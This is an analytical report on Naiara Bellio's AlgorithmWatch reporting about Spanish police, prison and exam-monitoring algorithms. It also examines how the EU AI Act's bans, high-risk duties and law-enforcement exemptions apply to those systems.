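# Naiara Bellio's coverage of the EU AI Act and its enforcement

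## Naiara Bellio's work and the law she covers

Naiara Bellio is a Spanish journalist who reports on automated decision-making, privacy and digital rights. She works for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin that investigates how companies and public authorities use algorithms. Several of the systems she has written about now fall, or may fall, under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose.

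Before joining AlgorithmWatch, she worked for Agencia EFE, Spain's national news agency, in Madrid and Argentina, and for the online newspaper elDiario.es. She also coordinated the technology section of Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking foundation, where she led international research on surveillance and data protection, according to her AlgorithmWatch staff page, *Naiara Bellio*. Her own profile listed her as interim head of journalism in 2025, but the staff page listed her as a reporter in May 2026. Either the interim post had ended by then or the page was out of date.

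Alongside her journalism, Bellio does research for advocacy groups, including Fair Trials, which works on criminal justice, and AlgoRace, a Spanish group that works on racism and AI. Her speaker biography for a 2024 journalism conference, Dataharvest's *Naiara Bellio*, also lists EuroMed Rights, a network of human rights organisations around the Mediterranean, among these groups and technology at borders among her research subjects. She was the researcher for Spain on Statewatch's *New technology, old injustice*, a report on police and criminal-justice technology, and collaborated on it with Ana Valdivia and Javier Sánchez Monedero of AlgoRace.

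### What she has signed

Bellio has published very little about the AI Act itself under her own name. Three AlgorithmWatch articles, all from 2023, certainly carry her byline, and none is about the Act. This count excludes her journalism in Spanish, which may well be the larger body of work.

The most substantial of the three is *Basque Country*, which the Oxford Internet Institute lists under 5 April 2023. It concerns EPV-R, a questionnaire that the Basque police, the Ertzaintza, use to estimate the risk of severe violence against a partner. The form has 20 questions and a maximum score of 48. Officers must ask at least 12 questions, including six of the most predictive. A score above 24 means severe risk, above 18 high, and above 10 medium. The result goes to the judge with the rest of the case file, which Bellio notes does not happen with other similar systems.

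One question adds a point if the victim or the offender is a "foreigner". Oskar Fernandez, the chief inspector who developed the police platform around the tool, told her this means someone from a non-Western culture, so a French person would not count. There seems to be no list of countries, and the officer decides who counts as foreign.

Accuracy is the more serious concern. A preliminary 2022 study found that EPV-R gave a low rating to 53% of cases already catalogued as high risk. Officers may raise the tool's rating but never lower it, and Fernandez said they normally do raise it. But the Ertzaintza does not count how often this happens, so nobody knows how many of the mistaken low ratings officers corrected.

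Fernandez's best argument was that no attacker had killed a victim under Ertzaintza protection since 2011. Bellio compared this with figures from Emakunde, the Basque women's institute, which show that 47 women were murdered between 2002 and 2020, 20 of them since 2011. She calls the two decades similar, though they look less similar per year, with roughly three murders a year before 2011 and two after. The numbers are far too small to credit the tool with the difference. The figures also don't show which women had protection, so they can't confirm or refute Fernandez's claim.

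Her sourcing has a weakness, because the chief evidence against EPV-R and the two most telling witnesses come from one team. Valdivia, the main academic critic in the article, co-wrote the 2022 study and also collaborated on the Statewatch research. Julián García, the former examining judge who describes a stalking case that the tool rated low, contributed to the study too. The article is open about both people's part in the study, and García's courtroom experience is his own, but a second, unconnected evaluation would be very valuable.

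*200 students failed their exams* is about the International University of La Rioja (UNIR), a Spanish distance-learning university. Around 200 of its students received zeros after Smowl, Smowltech's monitoring program, apparently flagged the position of their second camera. Bellio did not establish the cause or claim to. The article's firmest finding is that the student manual contained new wording on where to place that camera, which AlgorithmWatch found after the students' vice-chancellor had signed an internal statement denying any change to the rules or guidelines. The university said that staff and teachers review the evidence and decide who passes. One student told Bellio that her teachers thought the recorded images looked correct but still could not pass her straight away.

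The third article, *ChatGPT-like models boom, but small languages remain in shadows*, covers language models for Basque, Catalan and Galician. Researchers told her they had about 1.7 billion words of Catalan to train on, compared with up to 135 billion for a Spanish model. AlgorithmWatch also tested Meta's and TikTok's automated moderation by submitting an advertisement that discriminated against Black people and women. Both companies approved it in all three languages and in English, which suggests that the problem was not limited to small languages.

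AlgorithmWatch lists its eleven Spanish stories without bylines, so it is easy to credit Bellio with work that isn't hers. The February 2023 article on AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, is by Pablo Jiménez Arandia, a freelance journalist whose biography, like hers, is in AlgorithmWatch's *Fellows*. The April 2025 story on Veripol, police software for spotting false crime reports, comes from the Spanish newsroom Civio, which includes it in its list of articles, *The Latest*. A November 2024 piece on KeyCrime, an Italian predictive-policing company, does touch on the Act, but AlgorithmWatch's *Pierluigi Bizzini* credits it to Bizzini, a former fellow.

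The story closest to the Act, dated 28 March 2024, is about a Catalan prison that dropped plans to monitor inmates with AI, but it is unclear whether Bellio wrote it. Prison Insider's *Spain* (2024), which republished the summary, gives AlgorithmWatch as the source and no author, so the credit belongs to the organisation until a byline is found.

### A newsroom inside a campaigning organisation

AlgorithmWatch reports on the AI Act and also lobbies on it. In *Joint statement*, issued while the Act was still a draft, AlgorithmWatch and 191 other signatories told EU decision-makers that the text did not adequately protect migrants. The contact for *A guide to the AI Act, the EU's new AI rulebook* (2022), which AlgorithmWatch updated in June 2025, is Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, its head of policy, rather than a reporter. A shorter outline, *The AI Act* (2025), ends with an appeal for supporting members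 to fund research and "campaigning for change".

The two activities sometimes overlap. In *Campaign*, Chiusi argues that many border technology projects should never have received EU funding, and launches an initiative called BordersWithoutAI to track the money. The same text appears in AlgorithmWatch's *Stories* under 24 May 2024, between pieces on Polish electronic courts and automated public tenders in Italy.

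This affects how far to trust different parts of the reporting, though it doesn't make the reporting wrong. The organisation's politics matter little when an article relies on a document, a named official or a published count, because a reader can check it. They matter more in the choice of subject, since a risk score that works without problems is unlikely to become a story, and most in judgments about the law. Bellio's own articles do fairly well by this standard. She printed the Basque police's strongest claim, and in the exam story she reported that data protection authorities see no privacy violation in the two-camera arrangement that students had complained about.

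AlgorithmWatch's summaries of the Act are useful in the same way. They are clear and mostly accurate about what the law contains, but AlgorithmWatch also uses them to argue its position on what the law lacks.

### What the Act requires

The AI Act is mainly a product safety law. Most of its duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and a lighter set falls on the deployer, which uses the system. In the exam story, Smowltech would be the provider and UNIR the deployer. Providers outside the EU must also comply if they sell into it.

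Article 5 bans the practices at the top of the scale, in some cases with exceptions. The banned practices include using AI to purposefully manipulate people to their detriment, to deduce someone's race, political beliefs or sexual orientation from biometric data, and to recognise emotions at work and in education.

High-risk systems rank below these and are legal under set conditions. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, employment, policing, migration and the courts. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must provide that oversight. If the system malfunctions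 or does harm, the deployer must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

Public bodies, and some private ones, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use certain high-risk systems. AlgorithmWatch doubts that these assessments will achieve much, because deployers have to identify risks but not mitigate them. That is a little harsh, since Article 27 also requires deployers to describe what they will do if a risk materialises, though this is much weaker than a duty to fix the problem first.

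Two of Bellio's three subjects are on the Annex III list or close to it. The list explicitly includes software that detects cheating in exams and police systems that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which sounds exactly like EPV-R. But EPV-R is a fixed sum over 20 answers, so it may well not count as AI under the Act. The Act's definition requires a system to infer from its input how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. Bellio's article makes the factual part of this argument, that many such tools predate the excitement about AI and use no machine learning. If the narrow reading holds, a police force could escape the Act by keeping its algorithm simple, even if that algorithm does as much harm as a complex one.

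Providers can also avoid the high-risk class by judging for themselves that a listed system poses no significant risk. AlgorithmWatch blames industry lobbying for this exemption. It is narrower than the complaint suggests, because under Article 6 a listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk.

A third tier carries only transparency duties. People must be told that they are dealing with a chatbot, unless that is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Other systems, such as spam filters, carry no new obligations of this kind. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules that apply regardless of tier.

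Anyone significantly affected by a high-risk system's decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national authority. Fines for prohibited practices run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for supplying incorrect information. The Act does not apply to military, defence or national security uses, and police and migration authorities have further exemptions that governments and campaigners fought over until the end of negotiations.

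### From proposal to application

The Act grew out of a strategy that the European Commission published in 2018 to promote investment in AI and its uptake, as *The European Union's AI Act* recounts. The main dates since then are these:

- April 2021: the Commission proposes the Act.
- June 2023: the European Parliament adopts its negotiating position. Later that year, Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate* had the Commission pushing to finish the talks by the end of December.
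- December 2023: Parliament and the member states reach a political deal.
- 13 March 2024: Parliament votes for the final text.
- 21 May 2024: the Council, which represents the member states, approves it, as Yusifli (2024) records.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force, the date on which Euronews ran its guide for companies.
- 2 February 2025: the bans on prohibited practices begin to apply.
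- 2 August 2025: the deadline for member states to name their national authorities. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, found that the formal designations were still incomplete a week beforehand. Duties for general-purpose models start on the same day.
- 2 August 2026: the original date for most of the rest, including the duties for high-risk systems on the Annex III list.
- 2 August 2027: the original date for high-risk AI in regulated products.

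The last two dates, for the high-risk duties, are later in the digital omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the Commission's November 2025 proposal, the duties for listed systems would start by 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 2 August 2028. AlgorithmWatch's guides from the summer of 2025 predate the package and give August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The consolidated text of the Regulation gives the date that applies to a given system.

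The treatment of older systems may matter even more in Spain, where the Ertzaintza has used some version of its questionnaire since 2007. Article 111 exempts fewer of these systems than AlgorithmWatch suggests when it tells readers that the law does not apply retroactively to systems already in use. The bans cover old systems too, and an existing high-risk system comes under the rules once its design changes significantly. Even without such a change, the Act as adopted requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities, such as police forces and prison services, to comply by 2 August 2030.

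## Case reports and field research on Spanish prisons and police

### The prison project that Catalonia dropped

In January 2024 the government of Catalonia dropped a plan to use software to monitor prisoners and interpret their behaviour, citing the AI Act. The Act was not yet law, and its first bans were more than a year away. This is probably the clearest Spanish case of the Act changing what an authority did, but it is hard to interpret.

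The prison was Mas d'Enric, near Tarragona. The contract notice, in Mena Report's *Ec 2023 15 Contracting Of Services To Develop A Technological Solution* (2023), was for the development of an AI system that would predict and prevent internal security incidents. Statewatch describes facial recognition and video analysis cameras that would detect "non-verbal expressions and attitudes indicative of illicit behavior" in real time. The Catalan authorities were paying for the system with some funding from the European Union, and they meant to extend it to other prisons in the region.

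Accounts differ on how far the project got. Statewatch writes that the justice department started a pilot in 2023, whereas AlgorithmWatch reported in March 2024 that the government had approved the software but never introduced it. AlgorithmWatch is the better source here, since its story is the only one Statewatch cites for the case. The summary on Prison Insider repeats the same story, so all three accounts rest on one report. The Catalan government may have had other reasons to stop, such as cost or poor early results, and could have found it convenient to blame a new EU law. Nothing published suggests this, but a single news story isn't enough to rule it out.

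### What the Act would have required of the prison

None of the Act's bans clearly covered the project. The ban on emotion recognition comes closest, because the Act defines emotion recognition systems to include software that infers people's intentions from their faces or movements. But the ban applies only in workplaces and education. A prison is a workplace for its guards, so cameras that also analysed them might have been illegal, though a supplier could probably have excluded staff from the analysis. The ban on live facial recognition by police applies only in publicly accessible spaces, and the Act's recitals explicitly exclude prisons from these. The ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime probably would not cover software that reacts to what a prisoner is visibly doing.

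The project would have looked much more doubtful a few months earlier. In its June 2023 negotiating position, Parliament also wanted to ban emotion recognition in law enforcement, which the Act defines to include carrying out criminal sentences. Negotiators dropped that part of the ban in the December deal. Catalan officials who followed the talks therefore had good reason to worry during 2023, but less reason by January 2024.

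The Mas d'Enric cameras would almost certainly have fallen into the remaining class, high-risk systems, because Annex III lists both emotion recognition and remote biometric identification. The supplier and the prison service would then both have had duties, but the split between them is not clear-cut, because the Act also counts a body as the provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The Catalan justice department might well have done this.

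The provider has to manage risk for as long as the system is in use. It must identify foreseeable dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against thresholds it set beforehand. At Mas d'Enric, someone would have had to decide in advance how many false alarms about prisoners were acceptable. It is useful to make a prison service answer that question, which it can easily avoid when the product is a camera that simply "detects" bad intentions.

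The provider must design the system so that staff can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it, and the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If the cameras had identified prisoners by their faces, two people would normally have had to confirm each match before anyone acted on it, although EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement.

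Both the provider and a public-sector deployer must also register in an EU database. Entries for biometric systems in law enforcement go into a non-public section, so the regulator would have learned about the system at Mas d'Enric from its registration, but prisoners and the press would not have.

The fundamental rights impact assessment fits this case best. Before first use, the prison service would have had to set out:

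- how it would use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system would affect, and what harm it could do to them;
- how staff would oversee it;
- what the service would do if the harm occurred, including how people could complain.

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems against the Act, but does not have to wait for approval. The duty to write an assessment could not have forced the department to stop, though an honest assessment might have persuaded it to.

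The Act does not set a method for these assessments, but Catalonia has developed one. According to Ara's *The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights* (2025), the Basque Country, Croatia, Malta and Brazil have already adopted it. It would be very interesting to see the model applied to the project that the Catalan government abandoned.

The transitional rule weakens the legal explanation further. If Catalonia had put the cameras into service before the high-risk duties began, it would have had until 2030 to make them comply, under the deadline for older public-sector systems. A significant design change would have ended that grace period early, but installing the same software in a second prison would probably not have counted as one. The department could therefore have run the system for about six years without meeting any high-risk duty. The Act gave Catalonia a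 practical reason to stop, because a system bought in 2023 might have needed an expensive overhaul by 2030, but hardly any legal reason to stop in January 2024.

Data protection law was the real legal obstacle at that point. A German project gives some idea of its effect. In Lower Saxony, the developers of an AI video system for prisons first planned to use it in communal areas to detect prisoners passing each other forbidden objects. Statewatch reports that the state's data protection authority heavily criticised this plan, and the project's declared purpose is now suicide prevention. The project continues, and uses footage of real suicide attempts and violence to train the system.

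### The Spanish research for Statewatch

*New technology, old injustice*, the 2025 report for which Bellio was the Spanish researcher, has one paragraph on Mas d'Enric. Griff Ferris and Sofia Lyall wrote the report, drawing on studies by national teams in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. Statewatch lists the Spanish study, by AlgoRace, as a separate output. A statement about Spain in the combined report may therefore not be a finding by Bellio, Valdivia and Sánchez Monedero.

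During 2023 and 2024, the national teams interviewed academics, developers, officials and people affected by the systems. They also sent freedom of information requests, searched public documents such as contracts and internal evaluations, and reviewed the technical literature. In Spain, government departments refused several interview requests from AlgoRace, even though the people it wanted to interview had agreed to speak individually. When departments did answer requests for information, their replies were often sparse and evasive.

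Statewatch's report cites the Spanish study in its endnotes for only one claim, that complaint about evasive replies, but it cites the other three national studies repeatedly. For almost everything else on Spain, Ferris and Lyall cite newspapers, academic papers and official documents. They may have taken many of these references from AlgoRace's study, in which case Bellio's team did more of the work than the endnotes show. Either way, the Spanish claims are only as reliable as those older sources, some of which are quite weak.

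According to its website, the Spanish company EuroCop makes software that combines police records with socio-economic data and video surveillance to produce heat maps of expected crime and patrol routes. Statewatch reports that seven regions use a EuroCop system, including nearly all police forces in Madrid. Its source is a February 2021 article in the Spanish newspaper El Salto, so the count was four years old when Statewatch published it. Neither the website nor the article shows whether the forces that bought from EuroCop use the crime prediction function.

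The evidence is weaker for P3-DSS, a system that helps the Spanish National Police plan patrols. Statewatch writes that police use it nationally, but the reference is a 2015 paper in which Camacho-Collados and Liberatore proposed the system. That paper isn't evidence of what police were doing ten years later.

Statewatch also found that the developers of P3-DSS divided Madrid's residents into groups by nationality and calculated a "police contact goal" for each, meaning the patrol time the group should receive given its size. Statewatch treats the groups as stand-ins for race and warns that such data can tie crime to ethnicity. That is a reasonable fear about nationality data in general, but the 2023 paper it cites is titled "Towards social fairness in smart policing" and refers to "racial" fairness, and a target based on group size looks like an attempt to stop patrols from concentrating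 on foreigners. The attempt may fail, or police may never have adopted it, but I think Statewatch should still have mentioned that fairness was the stated aim.

The AI Act might not cover EuroCop or P3-DSS. The European Commission's guidelines place location-based prediction outside the ban on predictive policing. The high-risk duties might not apply either, because the policing entries in Annex III concern assessing people and evidence and do not clearly include maps of likely burglaries.

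### VioGén and RisCanvi

VioGén is the national counterpart of the Basque questionnaire that Bellio wrote about in 2023. Police use it to estimate the danger to someone who has reported gender-based violence, and the score affects how much protection she gets. Officers might check on her by phone if the score is low, or watch her home or assign her a patrol if it is extreme. The system had assessed around 770,000 cases by September 2023, according to interior ministry statistics that Statewatch cites.

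Statewatch writes in the present tense that officers follow VioGén's score in 95% of cases, but its source is a 2014 doctoral thesis. Even a current figure would not show whether officers defer to the system or check its scores carefully and find them right, because both could produce 95% agreement. To find out, researchers would have to examine the cases where the score was wrong and count how often officers noticed.

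Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, made other criticisms of VioGén in a 2022 external audit. The system relies on the officer's account of what a woman said rather than on her own testimony, so a careless interview produces an unreliable score. It also has no data on violence that women never report, which is a particular problem for migrant women. The first criticism seems stronger to me, since the second would apply to any police procedure.

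RisCanvi estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and prison staff use it in decisions on parole and temporary release. It is a Catalan tool, although Statewatch places it in "Spanish prisons". Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government reports that all prisons under the Catalan government have used it since 2010. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* (2021), professionals interview each inmate every six months, or more often if the prison sees a reason, and enter their findings on a fixed set of risk factors. A statistical model then rates the risk as high, medium or low. About 750 people worked with the tool every day in 2021, and 100 of them were "validators", who decided whether the level of risk matched the information their colleagues had entered.

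This is formally more human oversight than most such systems have, but it seems to work less well in practice. The Blavatnik School of Government page describes a tool that inmates don't know about and that many staff don't trust and haven't been trained to use. Eticas audited RisCanvi in 2024 and found "substantial deficiencies" in its reliability, as Desmarais (2024) reported for Euronews. Eticas called this the first adversarial audit of the tool, which means that outsiders carried it out without relying on the operator's cooperation.

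Statewatch goes further, saying that RisCanvi discriminates by socio-economic status. Its evidence is that the tool gives higher scores to people with unstable jobs or finances, without family support, or with relatives who have criminal records. This list of factors doesn't prove that the tool exaggerates the risk of poor prisoners. Proving that would require comparing predictions with later offences for each group. The list is enough, though, to support a charge of discrimination if the objection is that nobody should stay in prison longer because of a parent's criminal record, and better accuracy would not answer that objection.

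A third tool, DRAVY, assesses prisoners for signs of jihadist radicalisation, and those with high scores face stricter conditions. Statewatch reports that it wrongly predicts a high risk for almost half the people it assesses. The claim comes from the prison administration's own 2021 validation study, which is an unusually good source for a criticism. The wording still needs care, because an error for half of everyone assessed would be far worse than an error for half of those the tool flags.

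Annex III covers the purposes of both VioGén and RisCanvi, but only if the tools are AI. *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (Martínez Garay et al., 2024) describes only Veripol, the police tool for spotting false reports, as artificial intelligence. The case for excluding RisCanvi is weaker than for the Basque questionnaire, which simply adds up points, because RisCanvi's weights may come from a statistical model fitted to data on past prisoners. A court could rule either way. If VioGén and RisCanvi count as AI, the 2030 deadline applies to them too.

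Martínez Cristóbal, of Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid, argued in July 2026 that the Act's human oversight duty is ineffective in practice for these tools because staff set aside their own judgement. Martínez Cristóbal attributed this partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own, and partly to caution, since following the score is safer for an official. The second explanation is very plausible, because an officer who wrongly lowers a woman's risk rating has much more to explain than one who followed the software. But the article rests on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents, and the high-risk duties had not begun to apply when it appeared. Its conclusion is therefore a forecast based on how oversight works now, and better training or a different design could still prove it wrong.

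### Why Veripol ended

As at Mas d'Enric, a Spanish authority gave up a controversial system, Veripol, as the Act was coming in. The National Police introduced Veripol in 2018 to flag robbery and theft reports that might be false, based on their wording. An officer had sorted the reports used to train it into true and false, but Statewatch points out that police had not resolved all of those cases, so to some extent Veripol learned what one officer found suspicious.

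Civio found that police ran about 84,000 complaints through Veripol between 2018 and October 2020, but only 3,762 in all of 2022. The monthly rate fell by nearly 90%. Police stopped using Veripol in October 2024. According to AlgorithmWatch, the interior ministry's explanation was that the tool had no validity in judicial proceedings.

The Blavatnik School of Government instead links the end of Veripol to changes in EU regulation, but the ministry's own explanation is much more likely. The timing is possible, since the Act had entered into force two months earlier. But most of the decline in Veripol's use came by 2022, before negotiators had agreed on the Act, and the ministry had no obvious reason to hide a legal motive. The Act also didn't require the police to stop using Veripol. Annex III classifies lie detectors and tools that judge the reliability of evidence as high-risk rather than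 prohibited, and the transitional rule would have protected Veripol until 2030. The Act may still have been a further reason not to repair a tool that officers had already largely abandoned.

The failure of KeyCrime in Italy raises the same difficulty. Milan police had used the company's prediction software since 2008. IJ4EU, a fund for investigative journalism in Europe, attributes the company's liquidation to delays in obtaining EU approval. This can't be quite right, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, and even under them the makers of most police software assess their own products. Statewatch reports, more believably, that the company blamed financial uncertainty around the Act and the possibility of a ban. Customers may well have hesitated for that reason. But a failing company has an interest in blaming regulation, and Italian police still use XLAW, another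 prediction system.

These cases show that some officials and companies mention the Act when they drop a project, and Mas d'Enric suggests that even the prospect of regulation can be enough for them to do so. They don't establish how often this happens, because cancelled projects make good stories about the law, and usually no one asks whether the managers of a project that went ahead considered the Act. To estimate the effect, researchers would need a list of comparable projects from before 2024 and a record of what became of each, including the internal legal advice. The refusals AlgoRace met suggest this would be difficult. Meanwhile, some surveillance has clearly grown. In January 2025, a year after Catalonia dropped its prison cameras, Madrid's municipal police had at least 83 AI cameras on the streets and planned to install another 38.

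## The exemptions for police and migration authorities, and how critics judged them

None of the Spanish tools in the case reports is clearly illegal under the AI Act, partly because governments negotiated exemptions for police, prison and migration authorities. Some of these exemptions remove much more protection than others, and critics have overstated several of them.

The digital omnibus became law in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the main police exemptions remain and that the later dates are final. The duties for high-risk systems in policing and migration start on 2 December 2027.

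### National security

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act, whatever type of authority uses them, so police can rely on the exclusion too. AlgorithmWatch correctly warns that governments invoking it can use even prohibited AI without the Act's safeguards.

Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) go further in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, an investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe. They write that police with national security concerns could now freely aim AI surveillance at climate demonstrations. That seems too strong, because Article 3 counts preventing threats to public security as law enforcement. Ordinary protest policing therefore stays under the Act, as does police use of a camera network that also serves national security. But nobody has to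 approve a police force's claim of national security. A force that makes this claim doesn't have to register the system or notify a regulator, so an outsider would find it very hard to show that the claim was false.

The courts may narrow the exclusion. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Investigate Europe that the EU Court of Justice had interpreted national security exceptions narrowly in 2020 and 2022 and had required states to justify them. Those rulings concerned telecoms companies that kept customer data, so they probably limit the exclusion less when an intelligence service runs its own software. EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025), a guest article by the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan, adds that the EU treaty leaves national security to the member states but does not require excluding it completely from EU law.

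Article 2(4) also exempts foreign authorities and international organisations that cooperate with European police, if they provide "adequate safeguards" for fundamental rights. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, published in April 2025, gives the example of INSIGHT, an analysis platform Interpol is developing. European police could send data to INSIGHT and use the results, even though the platform doesn't have to comply with the Act. A European force that ran such a system itself would still have a deployer's duties.

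### Facial recognition

Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. In practice this mostly means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Police may still do it where strictly necessary to:

- find a missing person, or a specific victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
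- locate or identify a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of crime, from murder to environmental crime, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. They may search only for a specific person, and they must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment beforehand.

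Police also can't use these exceptions until their member state passes a law that allows live facial recognition. A state may set stricter conditions or allow none of the exceptions. Maggiore and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that within days governments would have the power to track citizens in public, but this claim omits the need for a national law.

The rules are much looser when police search recorded footage. Article 26(10) gives them up to 48 hours to request authorisation, and they need none for the first identification of a suspect based on objective facts. AlgorithmWatch objects that suspicion of any crime is enough, which is roughly correct. Danes je nov dan claims that police could identify protesters from recordings even without suspicion of a crime. Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, but a "foreseeable threat" of an offence counts as a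 link, and police might well find such a threat at a protest. The group makes a stronger point when it calls the distinction between live and later identification arbitrary, since a protester loses her anonymity either way.

### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical and safety reasons. Police and border guards may still use such software, which is classed as a high-risk system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, made what is probably the best objection. According to Statewatch, it pointed out that the ban rests on the imbalance of power between employers or schools and the people they watch, and that this imbalance is even greater with police and border authorities.

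The minutes that Maggiore and colleagues quote give no real reason to treat police more leniently than employers. Denmark's ambassador argued in November 2023 that any ban must be proportionate and apply only where there is a risk of discrimination, but that argument supports a narrower ban in every setting.

Article 5(1)(g) bans inferring traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, but makes an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The English wording leaves it unclear whether police are fully exempt. Statewatch found that the Spanish version supports the broad reading, while the Supervisor has warned against treating the clause as a general exemption.

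In a paper of 24 November 2023, France asked to keep the ability to search for violent extremists by visible signs of belief, such as a badge. A badge is not biometric data, so a narrower exception might have been enough for that example.

### The ban on predicting crime

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that assesses the risk that someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The word "solely" severely limits the ban, because software that also uses evidence about a specific offence will usually be classed as high-risk instead. Annex III's high-risk list includes tools that assess the risk of offending "not solely" on the basis of profiling. It is unclear how much the additional evidence must contribute. Regulators have not yet clarified this, since Future of Privacy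 Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no enforcement action had been announced a year after the bans began to apply.

Another clause exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". Statewatch argues in *New technology, old injustice* that this exemption makes the ban meaningless, because police can say that their software supports human decisions.

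This argument ignores the condition about facts. Suppose police software ranks every young man in a district by how likely he is to commit a burglary, and the police have nothing that links any of them to one. The exemption doesn't apply, however carefully an officer reviews the list. It might apply if they had one man's fingerprints from a broken window. *Automating Authority*, by different writers at the same organisation, correctly says that police can't run such software over a large dataset to pick people out, but can use it on someone they have already singled out. Maggiore and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that human oversight is enough to make these systems legal.

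Statewatch may still be right that the ban covers few or none of the systems it studied. VioGén and the Basque questionnaire estimate the danger to a victim, which Annex III lists separately. RisCanvi assesses people already convicted in court, so its score probably doesn't rest on profiling alone. These tools therefore seem to fall outside the ban more because of the word "solely" and the choice of what to ban than because of the exemption.

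The ban covers predictions about a person, so it does not apply to systems that predict where crime will happen. The Commission published guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025. Statewatch and *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, both note that these guidelines are non-binding, so the Court of Justice could disagree with them.

There is a good argument that the distinction between targeting places and targeting people is too neat. In Berlin, police may check people without concrete suspicion in areas they have designated as "affected by crime". A residents' initiative told researchers that the checks around Görlitzer Park fall almost exclusively on Black people and other racial minorities. In France, a source told the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net that police used predicted hotspots to persuade prosecutors to authorise identity and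 vehicle checks. Both examples show that labelling an area as prone to crime can weaken the legal protection of everyone who walks through it, though neither proves that the software caused discrimination.

### What police can keep secret

Article 49(4) also requires other policing systems and migration systems to be registered in the closed section of the EU database, which would have hidden the Mas d'Enric cameras from the press. Entries there are shorter than the public ones. Statewatch notes that providers don't have to describe the data a system uses or its operating logic.

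This exemption may matter most for reporting like Bellio's. The exam-monitoring software she wrote about belongs in the public section if it counts as high-risk AI, while VioGén and RisCanvi would go into the closed one. Statewatch accepts that police have reasons to keep details of particular investigations secret, but argues that the public should know which methods they use. That distinction is sensible, since a public entry stating that Catalan prisons use a risk score would probably not help anyone commit a crime.

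The Act limits what even regulators can see. When a police force has developed its own system, Article 78(3) keeps the technical documentation on police premises, and only regulatory staff with security clearance may see it. Several duties to share information also exclude "sensitive operational data", which is data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings, and the Act does not make clear who decides what qualifies. Police may also test AI on people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm them.

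Statewatch goes too far, however, when it writes that there are "effectively no transparency measures" for predictive policing. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. For law enforcement, this duty is governed by an older EU directive on police data, which lets authorities delay or withhold the information, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. That reason fits a covert inquiry much better than a parole decision, so a prison service would struggle to use it to hide a risk score from a prisoner.

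Article 50's broad exemption for law enforcement concerns chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and generated content such as deepfakes, not risk scores. Statewatch seems to have applied the exemption to duties it doesn't cover.

According to *Automating Authority*, police are not automatically exempt from the right to an explanation in Article 86, but EU or national law can exempt them. A government that wants to deny prisoners an explanation therefore needs a legal basis. But people cannot ask about a score they do not know exists, and if authorities withhold notice often enough, Statewatch's conclusion will turn out to be roughly true.

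### Migration and the EU databases

The bans protect migrants less than other people. The ban on crime prediction doesn't cover predictions that someone will overstay a visa, and the ban on live facial recognition applies only to law enforcement. Protect Not Surveil, a coalition that campaigns on migration technology, tried and failed to extend the prediction ban to migration.

AlgorithmWatch slightly exaggerates when it concludes that none of the bans meaningfully applies to migration. The Act bars border authorities from building facial recognition databases by scraping the internet indiscriminately. It also bars asylum officers from using software to infer an applicant's sexual orientation from their face, because the disputed police exception in Article 5(1)(g) doesn't mention asylum.

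Danes je nov dan complains that the Act does not class predictive tools for profiling migrants as high-risk. Annex III does list as high-risk systems that assess whether an individual poses a risk of irregular migration, lie detectors, and tools for examining asylum and visa applications. The complaint is fair only for software that forecasts migration in general, which can also lead a government to close a migration route.

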